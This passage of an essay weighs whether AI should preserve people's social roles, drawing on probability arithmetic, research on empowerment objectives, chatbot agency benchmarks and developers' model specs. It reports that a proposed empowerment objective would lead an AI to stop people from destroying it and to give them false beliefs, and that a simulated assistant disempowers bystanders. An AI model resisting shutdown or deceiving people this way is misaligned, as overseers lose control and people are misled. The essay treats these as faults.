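The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if role loss harms people than if it doesn't.

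A mouse colony might collapse for many reasons that have nothing to do with people. Suppose a collapse has a probability of 55 percent if role loss harms people and 50 percent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so a collapse raises the odds that role loss harms people from 0.25 to 0.275. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 0.22. The AI still shouldn't give up other benefits to protect roles.

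Suppose a good study of people finds harm, and that this result has a 60 percent chance of occurring if role loss is harmful and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that role loss is harmful rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that role loss is harmful | Average gain from protecting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
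| None | | 0.20 | −1.0 |
| Mouse colony | 1.1 | 0.22 | −0.8 |
| Human study | 3 | 0.43 | +1.3 |

Six mouse results of this strength would be enough to pass 0.3 if they were independent, but books that retell the story of Universe 25 count together as one result.

The decision also depends on the policy. If the AI can keep roles open by giving up only 1 unit of welfare, protecting them is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1, so it can act before anyone collects more evidence. A town might do this by lending empty rooms to clubs. If the original policy gave up 3 units but prevented only half the loss, it would need a probability above 0.6, and even the human study would not provide enough evidence to justify it.

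Trying a policy on a small scale first can be better than adopting or rejecting it outright. If harm has a probability of 0.2, a perfect trial would have that chance of revealing it, and the AI would then protect roles for a net gain of 7 units. Otherwise it would not spend the money. The trial is therefore worth up to 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 units. A real trial would be worth less because its results could be misleading, and it makes sense only for a policy that people can stop.

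This arithmetic does not justify the figure of 10. A hedonist would put the loss at zero for someone as contented as Martin, while someone who thinks achievement is good in itself might put it much higher.

### Increasing what people can do

Some AI researchers hope to avoid such judgments by having an AI increase people's empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. Machines that assist people usually have to work out what a person is trying to do, which is hard when there are many possible goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that the machine instead increase the person's control over their surroundings, so that it could help without knowing the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presented a version that works in more complex settings.

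Alexander Klyubin and his colleagues gave the standard definition in 2005:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a series of actions and *S* is the state of the world afterward. *I* is their mutual information, meaning how much someone could learn about the outcome from knowing the person's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions.

Suppose a woman has to leave a hall through one of eight doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one room from eight. With only four doors, it falls to 2 bits. If all eight doors lead to the same room, it is zero, because her choice makes no difference. The yoked monkeys' devices did nothing, so they gave the monkeys no empowerment in this sense.

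Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant for programmers. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while typing predictable code and much more when making design decisions, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the next step became uncertain. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a comparison assistant 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. The study was small and did not measure participants' sense of purpose, but the design is a good model for an AI that does the tedious part of a task and leaves the decisions to the person.

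Empowering one person can disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. The assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment by moving boxes. In 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on the actions available to it, the assistant left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant would have. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then moved onto the goal and stayed there.

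Another assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. When Yang and colleagues let it freeze the bystander for three turns at a time, it disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts. They also had an assistant maximize the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander, which often helped the bystander, but the user reached fewer goals. An AI that helps people find roles would face the same conflict whenever two people want the only coaching job in town.

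The standard definition also ignores human error. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that an AI maximizing it would give people as many options as possible, even if they could no longer find the one they wanted. In their alternative, the AI estimates a person's chance of attaining each goal they might have. In the version they favor, it then adds up the squares of these chances and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, as before, but a goal with a 50 percent chance adds only a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one.

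Suppose Martin is choosing an evening class. With a list of six, he gets the class he wants 60 percent of the time. With a list of 20, he gets it only 28 percent of the time. The long list scores higher on the standard measure, at 4.3 bits to 2.6, but the short list scores higher on Heitzig and Potham's, at 1.1 bits to 0.65. By their measure, an AI that offers people roles should not simply offer as many as it can.

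Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the fewest options. Under one setting, if an AI takes away a person's last choice between two goals, no gain, however large, to three others who had the same choice can make up for it.

Heitzig and Potham also list faults in their proposal. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, because those who rely on it would then permanently lose power. This is a serious fault in an AI meant to keep people's options open, since getting rid of it is one of those options. So far they have analyzed only simplified situations, without human subjects.

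Even a perfect measure of empowerment would not measure purpose. Money gives people more options, so an AI that maximized empowerment might provide a large income and ignore roles. Martin can already do almost anything he likes, but nobody needs him to do any of it. Commitments that give people purpose can also reduce their options. The man who promised to look after his dying friend's garden can't easily move abroad. Empowerment is therefore more useful as a check that an AI isn't closing off people's choices than as the AI's only goal.

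### Do chatbots leave decisions to people?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) also tests how existing chatbots treat people's choices. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape the future willfully by taking action. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviors, and another graded the replies of 25 models. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault.

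| Behavior | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the crucial missing fact | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 34% |
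| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25 percent, compared with 56 percent for Meta's. Newer models were not reliably better. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent, but its Claude 4 models only between 12 and 24 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

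In the test on important decisions, a user asks the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Most models expressed hesitation but still recommended something. Someone who wanted frank advice might prefer such a reply to one that scored higher. People also disagree about what counts as supporting agency. When 468 people graded some of the replies, the AI grader matched the average of other people's grades better than individual graders did. Sturgeon and colleagues sensibly discourage developers from trying to maximize the scores.

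Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, and the chatbot told them how many hours to wait before replying.

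Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate or their judgments and actions don't reflect their own values. On this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. But if he was the ship's navigator, he has lost his role. A chatbot could do well on this measure and on the benchmark while automation left its users with nothing to do.

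### Roles as a source of influence

Roles may also matter because they give people influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover, even if no AI is hostile and no single step looks dangerous. As AI replaces people in the economy and in culture, the systems that shape society will depend less on people, and people will find it harder to make those systems serve them.

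Nurses can refuse orders and bus drivers can strike, but people who only receive a payment depend on the payer's continued generosity. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, providing income alone is riskier than it looks, even for people who are contented and have plenty of aims. Invented tasks would not reduce this risk, because a strike by the people doing them would disrupt nothing. Voluntary roles would help only if some of them carried real power, such as a seat on the board that decides how a city uses AI.

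*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The most extreme outcome depends on this, but workers could lose much of their bargaining power long before machines replaced all of them. A better reason to doubt the scenarios is that people have other sources of influence. Pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote. It is uncertain whether votes would still give people influence if the state no longer needed anyone's labor.

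### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles for how their models should treat people, and both ask for less than maximizing welfare. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It should also give weight to their long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest." For example, if a user wants to fix a bug in a way that seems wrong, Claude should voice its concerns and then do it the user's way.

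OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also requires models not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). That would rule out the self-protection that Heitzig and Potham expect from their objective. But the document describes how models should behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

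Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one. He complains that several principles already settle many of its new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A difficult case for human agency would be a widower who asks a chatbot to plan all his days and says he has never been happier. Respecting his choice would mean making the plans, while strengthening his ability to choose might mean encouraging him to make some of them himself.

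Treating individual users well can't guarantee that there will be enough roles. If every hospital manager asks an AI to automate the reading of scans, and the AI respects each manager's decision, radiologists may lose their jobs everywhere even though nobody chose that result. Governments and communities would have to decide which roles to keep open.

### Is protecting roles paternalistic?

A critic may object that any AI that protects roles is paternalistic, because it acts on a view of what is good for people that they may not share. The objection is fair for two of the four policies. A ban stops people from using machines they would choose to use, and a useless task can make people feel needed only if they don't know it is useless.

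Defenders of voluntary roles can reply that preserving options differs from prescribing a life. A town that maintains a swimming pool doesn't make anyone swim. An essay published by Forethought, a research organization, applies a similar distinction to humanity as a whole. It recommends aiming for "viatopia," a state in which people are well placed to work out what a good future would be, rather than trying to settle on the ideal society first, as utopians do.

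The reply works only if people can turn down a role without losing income, and can later leave one they have accepted. Suppose Martin declines everything the AI offers. An AI that preserves options would leave him to his walks and perhaps ask again in a year. If it cut his payment or got his friends to nag him, it would be dictating how he should live.

Preserving options still isn't neutral. The money for the repair workshop could have gone into larger payments, so residents who never use the workshop are paying for other people's options and should have a say in how much they pay. Some options also exist only if enough people take them up. A choir will fold if everyone stays at home, even if the town keeps the hall heated. An AI could tell residents that the choir needs two more altos, but it couldn't guarantee the choir's survival without forcing people to sing.

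The emphasis on individual choice is open to dispute. An article in Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's constitution as those of rich Western democracies, which treat the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. In a community where people inherit their duties, offering them alternatives could weaken the roles that already give them purpose. For example, an eldest son who has always expected to run the family farm would have to decide whether he wants to.

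An AI could let such communities keep their customs as long as members were free to leave. That would still put the son's right to leave above his parents' wish to keep him, which some people would reject. The best argument for putting his right first is that he can often come back if he regrets leaving, but if he isn't allowed to leave, he can't find out whether he would have been better off elsewhere.
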